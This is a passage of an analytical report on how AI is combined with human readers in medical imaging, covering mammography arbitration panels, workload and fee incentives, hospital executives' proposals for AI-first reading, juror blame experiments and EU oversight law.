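In the six lung cancer trials, the rate at which adjudicators sided with a reader ranged from 27.7% to 77.8%, and Beaumont and colleagues treat a low rate as a reason to investigate the reader. A screening service could likewise track how often its panels endorse the AI's recalls. A low rate could mean that the AI is poor or that the panel is prejudiced against it, and the service would need to follow up the women whose recalls the panel dismissed to find out which.

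### What the London panels did

Warren and colleagues tested arbitration on the mammograms of 45,602 women, most of them screened in 2016. One arm combined the original decisions of the two human readers, and the other combined the first reader's decision with the AI's. Under the two centres' own rules, 8,732 cases needed arbitration, and 22 accredited readers, working in pairs, settled them.

Each pair first looked at the current mammograms and any from the previous round. They then saw the paperwork with the human readers' opinions and, in the AI arm, the images with the AI's boxes but not its scores. This order let them form their own view before seeing anyone else's, although they did not have to record it. The panels also re-read the disputed cases from the two-human arm. This made the comparison fairer, because any effect of knowing that no patient depended on the result would apply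 to both arms.

| After arbitration | Two humans | One human and the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Specificity | 96.5% | 96.8% |
| Recall rate | 4.2% | 3.9% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 7.6 | 7.8 |

The difference in sensitivity was 1.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.7 to 3.2), which met the study's criterion for non-inferiority. The study used a margin of five percentage points for both sensitivity and specificity. This was very generous for specificity, since it would have allowed about 2,200 additional false recalls when the two-human arm had only about 1,600. The actual result was far inside the margin, and Warren and colleagues acknowledge that they could have used a smaller one.

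Sensitivity is close to 50% because the researchers counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months, including those found at the next screening round. The table shows the numbers of women on which the published percentages are based.

| When doctors found the cancer | Cancers | Two humans: flagged by either | Two humans: recalled after arbitration | Human and AI: flagged by either | Human and AI: recalled after arbitration |
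|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the original screen | 352 | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
| Between screens | 136 | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
| At the next screen | 235 | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |
| Total | 723 | 403 | 347 | 473 | 356 |

The original screening found 352 of the 723 cancers, so a panel that repeated every original decision would have had a sensitivity of 48.7%. Excluding the cancers from the next round, sensitivity would be 68.4% for two humans and 69.1% for a human and the AI.

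Before arbitration, the human and AI pair had flagged 70 more women with cancer than the two humans had. After arbitration, the difference was nine. Among interval cancers, the share flagged in the AI arm fell from 32.4% to 8.8%.

### The 93 cancers that panels dismissed

Panels overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer. Doctors had found 13 of these cancers at the original screen, 28 between screens and 52 at the next screen. In *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, Google's own account of the research, Xi and Golden (2026) write that the panels "mistakenly overruled" correct decisions in these cases. They propose building experts' trust in the AI and making its results easier to explain.

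All 93 decisions were wrong in hindsight, but some were reasonable. Expert radiologists could identify where the cancer was, or would later appear, for 84 of the women.

| What the AI had marked | Women |
|---|---|
| The cancer and nothing else | 24 |
| The cancer and other places | 20 |
| One of the woman's cancers but not another | 4 |
| Only places without cancer | 36 |

For the 36 women in the last row, the panel correctly judged a marked area harmless. If these women had been recalled, an assessment clinic might still have found the cancer, since it can take more images, but it would have started in the wrong place. The 24 women with a single correct finding are the clearest missed opportunities, about one in 1,900 of the women in the study.

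Accepting all of the AI's recalls would have been a poor solution. Panels correctly dismissed 2,307 of the AI's false alarms, or about 25 for every cancer they wrongly dismissed, whereas the AI arm's final results had only four false recalls per cancer. By the programme's usual standard, then, the panels were right to be strict with the AI's flags overall. But they had trouble telling cancers from false alarms, and also upheld 817 of the false alarms. This is hard for anyone, because only about one in 15 arbitrated cases was a cancer.

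Panels also dismissed 56 cancers when both readers were human. But they recalled 21 of the 51 women whose later cancers a human reader had flagged (41%), compared with 31 of 124 in the AI arm (25%). Panels may have distrusted the AI, but its flags may also have been weaker, since many were in the wrong place. The study can't separate the two explanations because the panels always knew which opinion was the AI's.

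The arbitrators showed some signs of distrusting the AI. On a five-point scale, 15 of the 21 who answered a survey chose "somewhat trusted", the second-lowest option, and one chose the lowest. Only one of the 22 arbitrators had used AI before. They trained with a ten-minute video and 100 example cases, followed by a short pilot to learn the viewing software. But twelve complained that the AI flagged too many calcifications, and twelve said it was unreliable when earlier images were available. Three-quarters of the 93 women had earlier mammograms, compared with half of all the women who went to arbitration in the AI arm. A slow-growing cancer that looks unchanged after three years is easy to dismiss as harmless.

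Warren and colleagues suggest giving the AI access to earlier images, displaying a confidence value for each box and reducing unnecessary marks. In the 93 overruled cases, the AI had placed an average of 1.27 boxes on areas without cancer, compared with 0.52 across all the women with cancer. Readers would probably find it easier to take correct marks seriously if there were fewer false ones. Warren and colleagues also suggest letting very high AI scores lead straight to recall. This would help only if the dismissed cancers had such scores, and it would mean recalling women on the AI's score alone.

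The panel currently has to choose between recalling a woman now and inviting her again in three years. In uncertain cases, it might be better to offer some women an earlier screen or additional imaging. A mammogram after one year could show whether a suspicious area is growing, but many healthy women would spend that year worrying.

### When the first human decisions define the truth

In the two-human arm, the readers flagged 100% of the cancers found at the original screen. This is true by definition, because those cancers were found through the original readers flagging them and the women having further tests. The human and AI pair could at best have matched this score, and flagged 99.1%.

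The standard can also undercount cancers that only the AI detects. Women recalled by the original readers had further tests, but women flagged only by the AI did not. If a woman in the second group had a slow-growing cancer that stayed undiagnosed for the next 39 months, the study counted the AI's flag as a false alarm. Following women through the next screening round reduces this problem but can't remove it.

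As in the study by Kelly and colleagues, however, the AI counts as having detected a cancer even if it marked the wrong place. By this measure, the AI alone detected 27% of interval cancers and 29% of next-round cancers. If the mark must be in the right place, these figures fall to 16% and 15%.

In the two-human arm, the study's own panels dismissed 26 cancers that the original process had recalled and diagnosed. Different arbitrators evidently reach different conclusions about the same women, so another panel might have decided some of the 93 dismissals differently, even with the same AI and display.

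### The arbitration workload

Using the AI increased arbitrations by 55 per 1,000 women (142%) at the first centre and by 25 per 1,000 (22%) at the second. The percentages differ so much mainly because the second centre, which also arbitrated cases that both readers wanted to recall, started from a much higher rate.

The human readers also flagged women at different rates at the two centres. At the second, 11.3% of women were flagged by at least one reader. At the first, the figure was about 7%, judging by the arbitration and direct-recall rates that Kelly and colleagues give for the same service. Readers are presumably more willing to flag women when they know that a panel will review every recall. The AI's specificity was similar at both centres, so replacing a human reader with it changed the workload more at the first, where readers had been flagging fewer women.

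Warren and colleagues report that the AI saved 36% of reading time at the first centre and 44% at the second, counting each arbitration as five ordinary reads. These savings are larger than their own counts support.

| | First centre | Second centre |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reads, two humans | 46,038 | 45,166 |
| Ordinary reads, human and AI | 23,019 | 22,583 |
| Arbitrations, two humans | 891 | 2,558 |
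| Arbitrations, human and AI | 2,158 | 3,125 |
| Published time saving | 36% | 44% |
| Saving as a share of all reading time | 33% | 34% |

At the first centre, the AI saved 23,019 ordinary reads but added 1,267 arbitrations. With each arbitration counted as five reads, the net saving was 16,684 reads. Two human readers would have needed 46,038 ordinary reads and 891 arbitrations, equivalent to 50,493 reads, so the saving is 33%. Dividing by the ordinary reads alone gives the published 36%. The same division gives the published 44% for the second centre and 40% for both together.

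The paper does not state its formula, but this match makes the explanation fairly certain. The calculation includes the additional arbitrations in the AI arm but omits from the total those that two human readers already needed. This matters most at the second centre, which already did many arbitrations. With a consistent total, that centre's large advantage almost disappears.

The AI also could not read the mammograms of 4,354 women, who still needed two human readers. Including these women's ordinary reads in both totals lowers the overall saving to about 31%. This is close to the 32% that Kelly and colleagues calculated for five services by counting everything.

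The time saved depends heavily on how long arbitration takes. The factor of five is meant to cover the total time of everyone involved. If two people arbitrated and each spent as long as five reads take, the saving would fall to 19% at the first centre and 24% at the second. The AI would save no time if an arbitration took as long as 18 ordinary reads at the first centre or 40 at the second, so it seems safe to assume some saving.

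But the people who save time may not be the ones who do the additional work. Kelly and colleagues note that some services let radiographers do ordinary reads but not arbitrations. Replacing a second reader with AI could then free radiographers while lengthening panel sessions for more senior staff. Panels also require two or more people at the same time, which is harder to schedule than the same amount of reading done alone.

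Arbitration rules affect patients as well as staff. In the studies that Roy and colleagues reviewed, the effect of using AI as an independent reader ranged from a 20% decrease in recalls to a 90% increase, depending on how arbitration worked and how often the human and the AI disagreed. A trial result for one product may not apply to a service that settles disagreements differently.

### Errors that never reach an arbitrator

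Arbitration can't correct a miss that the human and the AI share. In the London study, neither the first reader nor the AI flagged 250 of the 723 cancers. Many may have been invisible, but changing the panel's information could not have helped detect any that were visible.

*Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* (Baek, Oh and colleagues, 2026) shows how this limits the correction of the AI's mistakes. The study used 6,904 photographs of the retina from a hospital in Seoul. Three specialists had independently labelled every photograph without seeing the AI's results. The researchers then simulated a process in which the AI and one specialist read each photograph and another specialist settled disagreements. Two of the four authors work for VUNO, the company that makes the AI.

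The arbitrator's decision was the label this specialist had already given with all other opinions hidden, so the result was a majority vote. If the AI misses a disease, this process can catch it only if both specialists find it, because the first must disagree with the AI to trigger arbitration and the second must agree with the first.

| Disease | AI misses corrected | AI false alarms corrected |
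|---|---|---|
| Age-related macular degeneration | 2 to 20 of 67 | 230 to 338 of 358 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 17 to 20 of 37 | 65 to 70 of 72 |
| Retinal vein occlusion | 0 to 1 of 2 | 490 to 492 of 492 |

Across different pairs of specialists, arbitration removed most false alarms, but it corrected at most 30% of the AI's misses in macular degeneration, a disease of the central retina on which the specialists often disagreed. It corrected about half of the misses in diabetic retinopathy, where specialists agreed much more.

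The choice of specialists also affected how many of the AI's correct findings were kept in the final decision. One specialist flagged macular degeneration in only 7.8% of photographs, although 14.2% showed it. In the simulated process, sensitivity ranged from 84.2% to 95.0% depending on which two specialists worked with the AI, compared with 84.5% for the three specialists without it. Sensitivity was lowest with the two who flagged the fewest photographs. Because the AI was the same each time, these two seem to have cancelled out its contribution, much as the London panels did.

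These results probably understate the AI's value relative to humans, because the specialists' own labels helped define the correct answers and the AI's did not. Baek and colleagues acknowledge this. The simulation also can't show what would happen if arbitrators saw the AI's opinion. They might recover some findings they had overlooked, or defer to some of its mistakes.

For retinal vein occlusion, a blockage in a vein of the retina, disagreements rose from at most 0.3% of photographs with two humans to 7.3% with the AI. Because each arbitration counted as only one read, the process still appeared to save 46% of human reads. If each arbitration counted as five reads, as in the London study, the saving would fall to about 32%.

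### Testing what arbitrators should see

LIBRA, a study in Leeds of Kheiron Medical Technologies' Mia software, is the closest thing to a direct test of hiding the AI's result from human readers. Its registry entry, ISRCTN's *A prospective study to assess the impact and benefits* (2023), describes a plan to include about 6,900 women and randomly assign half to an additional AI read. Two humans read every mammogram and give their opinions without first seeing Mia's result. The random assignment is partly meant to keep them reading carefully.

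In the AI arm, a woman gets a normal result without further review only if neither the two human readers nor the AI, Mia, recommend recall. Disagreements go to arbitration, as do cases where all three recommend recall, and the arbitrators see all three recommendations. In the other arm, Mia analyses the images only after the study has finished collecting cases, so its recommendations can't influence anyone. The main outcome is how much more often arbitrators agree with Mia when they can see its recommendation.

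This is a clever way to measure the AI's influence, but a fair comparison would use only cases that the human readers would have sent to arbitration anyway. Some women reach arbitration only because Mia flagged them, and their counterparts in the other arm never do. The study can show whether arbitrators change their minds, but it is too small to show whether those changes are for the better. At eight cancers per 1,000 women, each arm would contain fewer than 30 cancers. In July 2026, ISRCTN listed the study as completed, with no results.

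LIBRA hides only the AI's opinion, and only in one arm. Neither LIBRA nor the London study gave the same disputed cases to panels under different kinds of blinding, and a published trial that did so is hard to find, if one exists. This lack of evidence matters for the EDITH trial. Fiona Gilbert of the University of Cambridge, who worked on the London study, says in an Imperial College London article by O'Hare that the study's results will help EDITH's researchers decide how to handle cases that the AI flags but a human considers normal.

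A direct test could reuse archived mammograms with known outcomes. Panels would see some disputed cases with no opinions, some with both opinions in an identical format, and some with the AI's opinion labelled. If panels recalled more of the cases the AI had correctly flagged when they did not know the source, without accepting more of its false alarms, distrust of the AI would be causing missed diagnoses. Each group would need about 150 later-diagnosed cancers that the AI had correctly flagged to detect a rise from 25% to 40% in the share that panels recall. The London study had 124 in its AI arm, so a few more centres of the same size would be enough.

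## Why institutions move towards AI-first reading

Hospitals and screening programmes have limited staff and money for reading images, and the safest reading order may require more than they have. The resulting pressure to move towards AI-first reading depends mainly on how many people already read each examination.

### One human reader or two

A programme with two human readers can save work with the AI as either first or second reader, but a hospital with one reader saves time only if the AI reads first. The table uses the earlier example of 10,000 women.

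| Human reads now | AI as second reader | AI-first reading |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 (two readers) | 10,000, plus more arbitration | 11,000 with triage |
| 10,000 (one reader) | 10,000, plus 587 second looks | 10,000 shorter reads, or far fewer if nobody reads the examinations that the AI clears |

In the British simulations, replacing the second human reader with AI cut the workload by about a third, even after counting the extra arbitrations. Triage in MASAI cut readings by 44%. A European programme that replaces the second reader to keep its human reads independent therefore still gets most of the saving that triage offers.

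Where one radiologist reads each scan, radiologists may not think it worthwhile to look again because of an AI result. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 remote radiologists about software that looks for bleeding in the brain. A third (22) agreed that the extra time spent on false alarms outweighed the benefits. Only two said they trusted the AI when it contradicted their first impression. The survey measured opinions, so it can't show how many bleeds the software caught. But a department would struggle to justify an extra step that takes time and rarely changes a radiologist's mind.

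AI drafts at Northwestern saved an estimated 29.4 seconds per X-ray when averaged over radiologists, or 49 minutes per 100 X-rays. Averaged over reports, the saving was about 18 seconds, or 30 minutes per 100. Requiring radiologists to look at the images and record a provisional opinion before opening the draft would reduce the saving by any time this added.

| Time the independent look adds per X-ray | Net saving per 100 X-rays, at 29.4 seconds each | Net saving per 100 X-rays, at 18 seconds each |
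|---|---|---|
| None | 49 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 10 seconds | 32 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 20 seconds | 16 minutes | 3 minutes lost |
| 30 seconds | 1 minute lost | 20 minutes lost |

Even if recording an opinion and looking again where the draft differs took only twenty seconds, it would use up most or all of the time saved. A hospital that buys drafting software to save time therefore has a strong reason to skip this step.

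### Shortages and waiting times

The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, to which every UK department responded, puts the shortage of consultant radiologists at 32%, or 2,313 full-time posts. The number of consultants grew by 4.3% in a year, while the number of complex scans such as CT and MRI grew by 9% in England. If these trends continue, the College expects the shortage to reach 40% by 2030.

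The College represents radiologists and calculated the 32% shortage itself, so the figure is open to argument. The delays are easier to verify. In 2024/25, more than a million examinations missed the 28-day reporting target, including nearly half a million complex scans. Only 19% of the doctors who run radiology departments say they have enough consultants for safe and effective care.

British hospitals cover the shortage of radiologists with overtime, temporary staff and outsourcing to teleradiology companies, which read scans remotely. This cost £362 million in 2025 and, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *NHS spent £1.4B on radiologist shortage fixes in 5 years*, £1.4 billion over five years. The Royal College of Radiologists calculates that the 2025 sum would pay 3,033 full-time consultants, which is more than the shortage.

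Plenty of doctors want the job, and about 11 compete for each first-year training post. But 38% of departments had a recruitment freeze in 2025, and specialty training takes nearly six years on average. The College's economic modelling suggests that 10% more training places would close half the gap after ten years. Hospitals could therefore reduce the shortage without AI, but not quickly, so software that is supposed to save time this year appeals to them.

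In the United States, the best evidence of strain is the growing wait for results. The Harvey L. Neiman Health Policy Institute analysed 2.9 million outpatient examinations paid for by Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65. It found that the time between scan and interpretation rose by 177% from 2014 to 2024, and that 92% of the increase came between 2022 and 2024 (Imaging Technology News, 2026).

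Radiology turnaround times rose substantially in 2024, but reports of the study differ on the size of that year's increase. Imaging Technology News gives 27%, while *Study Finds 33 Percent Increase in Radiology Turnaround Times for Medicare Beneficiaries* (Hall, 2026) gives 33.4%. The institute's earlier analysis found a rise of 113% up to 2023, which would imply about 30% for 2024.

Radiology Business' *Imaging interpretation turnaround times more than double over a decade* reports that the average turnaround time rose from about 2 hours 11 minutes in 2014 to 4 hours 37 minutes in 2023. These figures need careful interpretation because they are based on calendar days, so a scan taken at nine in the morning and read at five in the afternoon counts as a wait of zero. If every late report had come the next day, the averages would mean that the share of examinations read on the same day fell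 from 91% to 81%.

The American shortage also looks more stable than the British one. The American College of Radiology (ACR) describes projections in which the number of radiologists grows 20.9% by 2055, while demand grows between 17% for MRI and 25% for CT. A federal report projects that the country will have 90% of the radiologists it needs in 2038. But the share leaving the profession each year rose from 1.1% in 2014 to 2.5% in 2022, and the 20.9% projection assumes that departures stay at their recent level. If more radiologists leave, the gap will widen.

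### What AI has saved so far

Three-quarters of British radiology departments now use some form of AI, but few report that it has reduced their workload. Among departments that use it to help interpret images, 13% say it has reduced the work and 15% say it has increased it. One radiologist told the Royal College of Radiologists that AI slowed stroke reporting because radiologists had to check its results, which were often wrong and then had to be explained in the report.

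Departments that use AI to draft reports are the most positive, with 24% reporting less work and apparently none reporting more. But only 11% of departments use AI this way. Judging by the English figures, the census covers about 160 departments, so the 24% is probably about four departments. Some of these tools may also only tidy up dictation without analysing images.

The College concludes that the NHS should invest in AI for administrative tasks, and it counts report drafting as one of them. That label makes sense for software that formats a radiologist's own findings, but it is misleading for software that drafts reports from the images, because a draft that rules out a pneumothorax is an interpretation. A hospital could follow the College's advice and end up with AI-first reading without deciding to change the reading order.

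Radiologists may have to spend the time AI saves on reading more images. About a third of departments that use AI to help acquire images say it has increased their workload. The College suggests this may be because faster scanning produces more images to report. Employers could also expect more cases per shift once AI is in place. That would make it harder for a radiologist to ignore the AI's draft and read from scratch, even if hospital policy allows it.

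Evidence that quotas rise is lacking. The census has no figures on them, and the timing studies at Northwestern and in China did not track how managers used the time saved. Huang and colleagues estimated how many shifts drafts could save, which might give a manager a reason to change staffing, but the estimate is not evidence that any manager has done so.

### Fees for reading and for software

American insurers usually pay for each examination a radiologist interprets, and the fee is the same however many times the radiologist looks at the images. Suppose the fee for a chest X-ray is $10. A radiologist who takes 138 seconds per report earns $261 an hour, and one who takes 120 seconds with an AI draft earns $300. If an AI check after the read lengthens each report to 150 seconds, income falls to $240 an hour.

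Fees may also affect which examinations wait longest. Medicare sets doctors' fees partly by points called relative value units, which favour CT and MRI over X-rays, according to the Neiman researchers quoted by Hall. In 2024, waiting times rose by 35.4% for X-rays but only 11.6% for CT and 4.5% for MRI. The researchers also suggest that cancer and surgery patients need their CT and MRI results before their next appointment. But fees can't explain the whole pattern, because waits over the full decade rose far more for CT than for X-rays.

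X-rays are still a natural market for drafting software. Radiologists read many of them, quickly, and are paid little for each, so saving a few seconds per X-ray makes a large difference to what they earn from this work.

NHS radiologists earn a salary, so reading faster does not directly raise their pay. But hospitals send about 28% of CT scans to teleradiology companies. If a company charges per scan, its profit depends on reading speed, much as an American practice's does. Britain therefore has some of the same incentive to let AI read first, at least for outsourced scans.

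A separate payment for software can change these incentives, as it did with computer-aided detection (CAD). The FDA approved CAD for mammography in 1998 and Medicare began paying extra for it in 2002, according to the 2015 study by Lehman and colleagues. Clinics had been earning money from CAD for five years before a study as large as the one by Fenton and colleagues examined its effect on patients. That study, published in 2007, found little benefit. Medicare stopped paying separately for CAD in 2017, when it included the payment in the basic mammogram fee.

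Using CAD as a second reader was supposed to add time to every examination, yet CAD spread because the fee covered that time. Payment can therefore make a slower design financially attractive, as well as spread software before anyone has shown a benefit. An insurer that wanted independent reads could pay for AI only if the workstation had recorded the radiologist's opinion before showing the AI's result. This rule would be easy to audit, but it would not stop a radiologist from hastily recording "normal" to see the AI's answer.

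If no insurer pays for the AI, the buyer has to recover its cost another way. It can read more examinations or employ fewer people, both of which favour AI-first designs, or it can charge patients. RadNet, the American imaging chain that owns DeepHealth, has offered women an AI analysis of their mammograms for about $40. If every woman paid that and 8% of examinations went to a specialist, as in the DeepHealth workflow, the fees would come to $500 per specialist review. That would easily fund an additional human read, but women who can't pay would not get one.

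### Products and plans that put AI first

Some companies now build their whole service around AI-first reading. Natoe AI (2026) announced an "AI-native" teleradiology service for American hospitals in July 2026. Its software drafts a structured report and identifies possible findings before a radiologist opens the case. The radiologist then reviews, edits and signs the report. The company calls the drafts FDA-cleared but does not name the cleared device. It also gives no accuracy or timing results, so the announcement shows what companies are selling but not how well the service works.

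RadNet agreed to buy the teleradiology company ONRAD in October 2026, according to a brief item in Imaging Technology News. The purchase would give RadNet both breast AI and a remote reading service. The company could then compare AI-first and AI-second reading on a large scale, but it would also profit from whichever is faster.

Mitchell Katz, who runs NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the United States, said at a forum in March 2026, "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment," if regulators allowed it. Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace* reports that he saw "major savings" in having AI read mammograms first and radiologists check only the abnormal ones. Sandra Scott, who runs a small Brooklyn hospital with tight finances, called the idea a "game-changer".

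Katz was describing a workflow in which no radiologist reads the mammograms that the software calls normal. This report calls that arrangement AI with no human. If the software flagged 10% of mammograms, radiologists would read only those. They could correct its false alarms but would never see the cancers it missed. Changing New York's rules would not be enough to allow this, because federal mammography standards also require a qualified physician to interpret the images.

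David Lubarsky, who runs the Westchester Medical Center Health Network, told the same forum that his hospitals' AI was "actually better than human beings". He said that for women not at high risk, a negative result was wrong only about 3 times in 10,000. That figure is plausible if it counts cancers that a radiologist found on the same images. In Denmark, radiologists reading alone found 2.6 cancers per 10,000 low-score examinations. But the figure can't be compared with the error rate of human readers, which also includes cancers that appear later. In MASAI's double-reading group, interval cancers alone were about 18 per 10,000 women.

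Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) attributes the "better than human beings" remark to Katz and presents it as a claim about AI in general. Radiology Business attributes it to Lubarsky, who was talking about the system his own hospitals use. A claim about one product at one hospital network is weak evidence of how well AI would work at Katz's hospitals.

Radiologists responded angrily. Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, told Radiology Business that any attempt at AI-only reading would immediately cause harm and deaths. According to AuntMinnie's *ARRS*, Jack Brunner, radiology director for Los Angeles County's health department, called Katz's suggestion unrealistic and unhelpful. Suhail's prediction is probably too sweeping for the lowest-scoring mammograms, where the Danish results suggest that misses would be rare and slow to emerge. It is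 more convincing for emergency scans, because the draft text at Northwestern missed nine of 33 important pneumothoraces (collapsed lungs), which can't wait until a later screening round to be found.

Predictions that AI would replace radiologists have also been wrong before. Semafor notes that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that it would happen soon. According to the ACR, the number of American radiologists grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. Today's software is far better than it was in 2016, so Hinton's mistake doesn't prove Katz wrong. But a hospital that stops hiring radiologists because it expects AI to replace them would have too few if the software or the regulations arrived late.

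### When delay is the greater danger

The executives have a serious argument, because a scan can't help a patient until it is read. In the British census, 79% of the doctors running departments said they knew of patients whose condition had worsened because of delays caused by staff shortages. The Royal College of Radiologists also cites research showing that, in some settings, each month's delay in cancer treatment raises the risk of death by about 10%. A safety assessment that counts only the errors AI introduces would leave out the harm caused by delays.

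Suppose AI-first reading lets a department report 1,150 scans in the time that 1,000 take now, and that the additional 150 would otherwise wait a month. If 2% of scans show cancer, three patients get their diagnosis a month earlier. But if a missed cancer is found a year later, the department loses this benefit if the AI causes it to miss one more cancer in every 92. That increase would be far too small for any of the reader experiments to detect.

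The same calculation also favours AI-first reading. If good prompts help radiologists find one more cancer in every 92, the benefit is as large as that of shorter waits. The decision therefore depends more on whether the design finds more cancers overall than on how much time it saves. MASAI is the strongest evidence that an AI-first design can do this, because AI-supported reading found more cancers than double reading in that study, although its radiologists were experienced screening readers.

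For services with two readers, Baek and colleagues see the most promise for AI as an independent "first-pass" reader in research studies and drug trials, which need consistent results and rely heavily on several readers. The specialists in their simulation never saw the AI's results, so the simulation supports using AI to save a human read but is not evidence for showing the human the AI's answer first.

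Giles Maskell, a past president of the Royal College of Radiologists, wants more independent reading. In *The practice of radiology needs to change*, he estimates that English radiologists issue about 40 million reports a year and that at least a million contain errors, most of them harmless. He proposes making a second reader mandatory for certain "high-stakes" examinations, such as those where doctors strongly suspect a new or returning cancer, but acknowledges that a lack of staff has so far made this difficult.

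How much consultant time his proposal would take depends on how many examinations qualify. If 5% of the 40 million did, and a second read took ten minutes, the second reads would take about 333,000 hours a year. According to the Royal College of Radiologists, consultants spend 48% of their time reporting, which is roughly 850 hours a year for a full-time consultant who works 42 weeks. The proposal would then require about 390 more consultants, on top of the existing shortfall of 2,313.

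An AI second reader could make this practical. To use invented rates, if the AI disagreed with the radiologist on 10% of the two million examinations and each disagreement took three minutes to review, the reviews would need about 12 consultants. However, many complex scans have no software that could check the whole examination. Maskell also suggests that the same person could read the images on two separate occasions. Recording an opinion and then looking again with the AI's result would be a quick version of that, but without the fresh look that a gap between readings allows.

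### How jurors judge a missed finding

Fear of lawsuits could discourage AI-first reading. Bernstein and colleagues tested how the order of reading affects judgements of blame by giving 282 people an invented malpractice case. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the experiment, published in March 2026. In the case, a patient arrives at hospital with signs of a stroke. An AI correctly flags the CT scan as abnormal, but the radiologist sees no bleeding in the brain. The patient then receives a drug that worsens the bleed and suffers permanent brain damage, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026).

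Half of the participants read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, knowing the AI had flagged it. The others read that the radiologist had interpreted it first without AI and then with the flag, and had reached the same wrong conclusion both times.

| When the radiologist read the scan | Participants who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Once, with the AI's result | 106 of 142 (74.7%) |
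| Before and after seeing the AI's result | 74 of 140 (52.9%) |

The radiologist's mistake and the harm to the patient were the same in each group, so the difference of 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 11 to 33) comes from the procedure alone. Penn State says participants were almost 50% more likely to side against the radiologist who read once, but the figures give 41%. One sentence in AJMC reverses the result, although the numbers later in the article are correct.

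People also blame a radiologist more for missing something the AI found than for missing something the AI also missed. An earlier experiment by the same group asked 1,334 Americans about a missed brain bleed or lung cancer. According to AZmed, a company that sells radiology AI, 72.9% blamed the radiologist for the bleed when the AI had flagged it and 50.0% when the AI had missed it too. For the lung cancer, the figures were 78.7% and 63.5%.

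Fewer participants blamed the radiologist when they were told how often the AI raised false alarms. The share fell from 72.9% to 48.8% for the brain bleed, but only from 78.7% to 73.1% for the lung cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* Lawyers defending a radiologist should probably present the AI's error rate, but they can't count on it to persuade a jury.

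Given these results, radiologists can protect themselves either by reading the scan before seeing the AI's answer or by simply agreeing with the AI. Agreeing does them no harm. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State that disagreeing with AI is risky for radiologists because it can count against them if they are wrong. When they defer to avoid that risk, patients undergo unnecessary tests and everyone pays more for healthcare. Liability therefore discourages AI-first reading only if a practice responds by changing the reading order. Otherwise, it gives radiologists another reason to defer to the AI.

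In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein says each practice has to weigh the longer reading time against the lower legal risk. As a rough example, a group that reads 100,000 CT scans a year might face one claim a year in which the AI was right and the radiologist was wrong. If losing costs $2 million and an extra read lowers the chance of losing by 22 percentage points, the extra read saves $440,000 a year, or $4.40 per scan. If a minute of a radiologist's time costs $5, the extra read pays for itself when it takes less than 53 seconds per scan. Most malpractice cases settle out of court, but the same reasoning applies because the expected verdict influences the size of the settlement.

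The experiment was limited because participants read a short description online and did not hear expert witnesses or discuss the case with other jurors. The AI was right in both versions, so the experiment does not show whether reading twice would help a radiologist when the AI also missed the bleed. It also did not include a radiologist who made the correct diagnosis and then dropped it because the AI disagreed. In the Milan experiment, readers did this in about a third of the cases where the AI's recommendation was wrong. A hospital that stores provisional reads would have a record of every such reversal, and a jury might judge a reversal more harshly than an ordinary miss.

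A hospital that chooses a faster workflow benefits directly from the time saved, but an individual radiologist may carry the legal risk of a missed finding. In a European survey that *Radiologist burnout* cites, 41% of respondents expected radiologists to bear legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

### Human oversight in EU law

European law will require human oversight of medical AI, but it does not specify whether the human or the AI must read first. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, AI in a medical device generally counts as high-risk if an outside body has to assess the device. Article 14 requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, disregard or override its output, and stay aware of automation bias. Hospitals that use such a system must assign its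 oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

These duties do not yet apply because an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, including medical devices, the new date is August 2, 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026).

A draft report that a radiologist can edit or delete would probably satisfy Article 14, even if the radiologist sees it before the images, and so would AI marks that appear from the start. The requirement to stay aware of automation bias could be used to argue for a provisional read, but a manufacturer might meet it with a warning and some training, which did little to prevent errors in Strasbourg. Closing normal examinations with no human reader would be harder to reconcile with the article, because nobody would look at the individual result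 in time to override it.

The Act requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that recognises faces in a crowd, before anyone acts on it. There are some exceptions for policing and border control. The Act has no similar rule for medical images.
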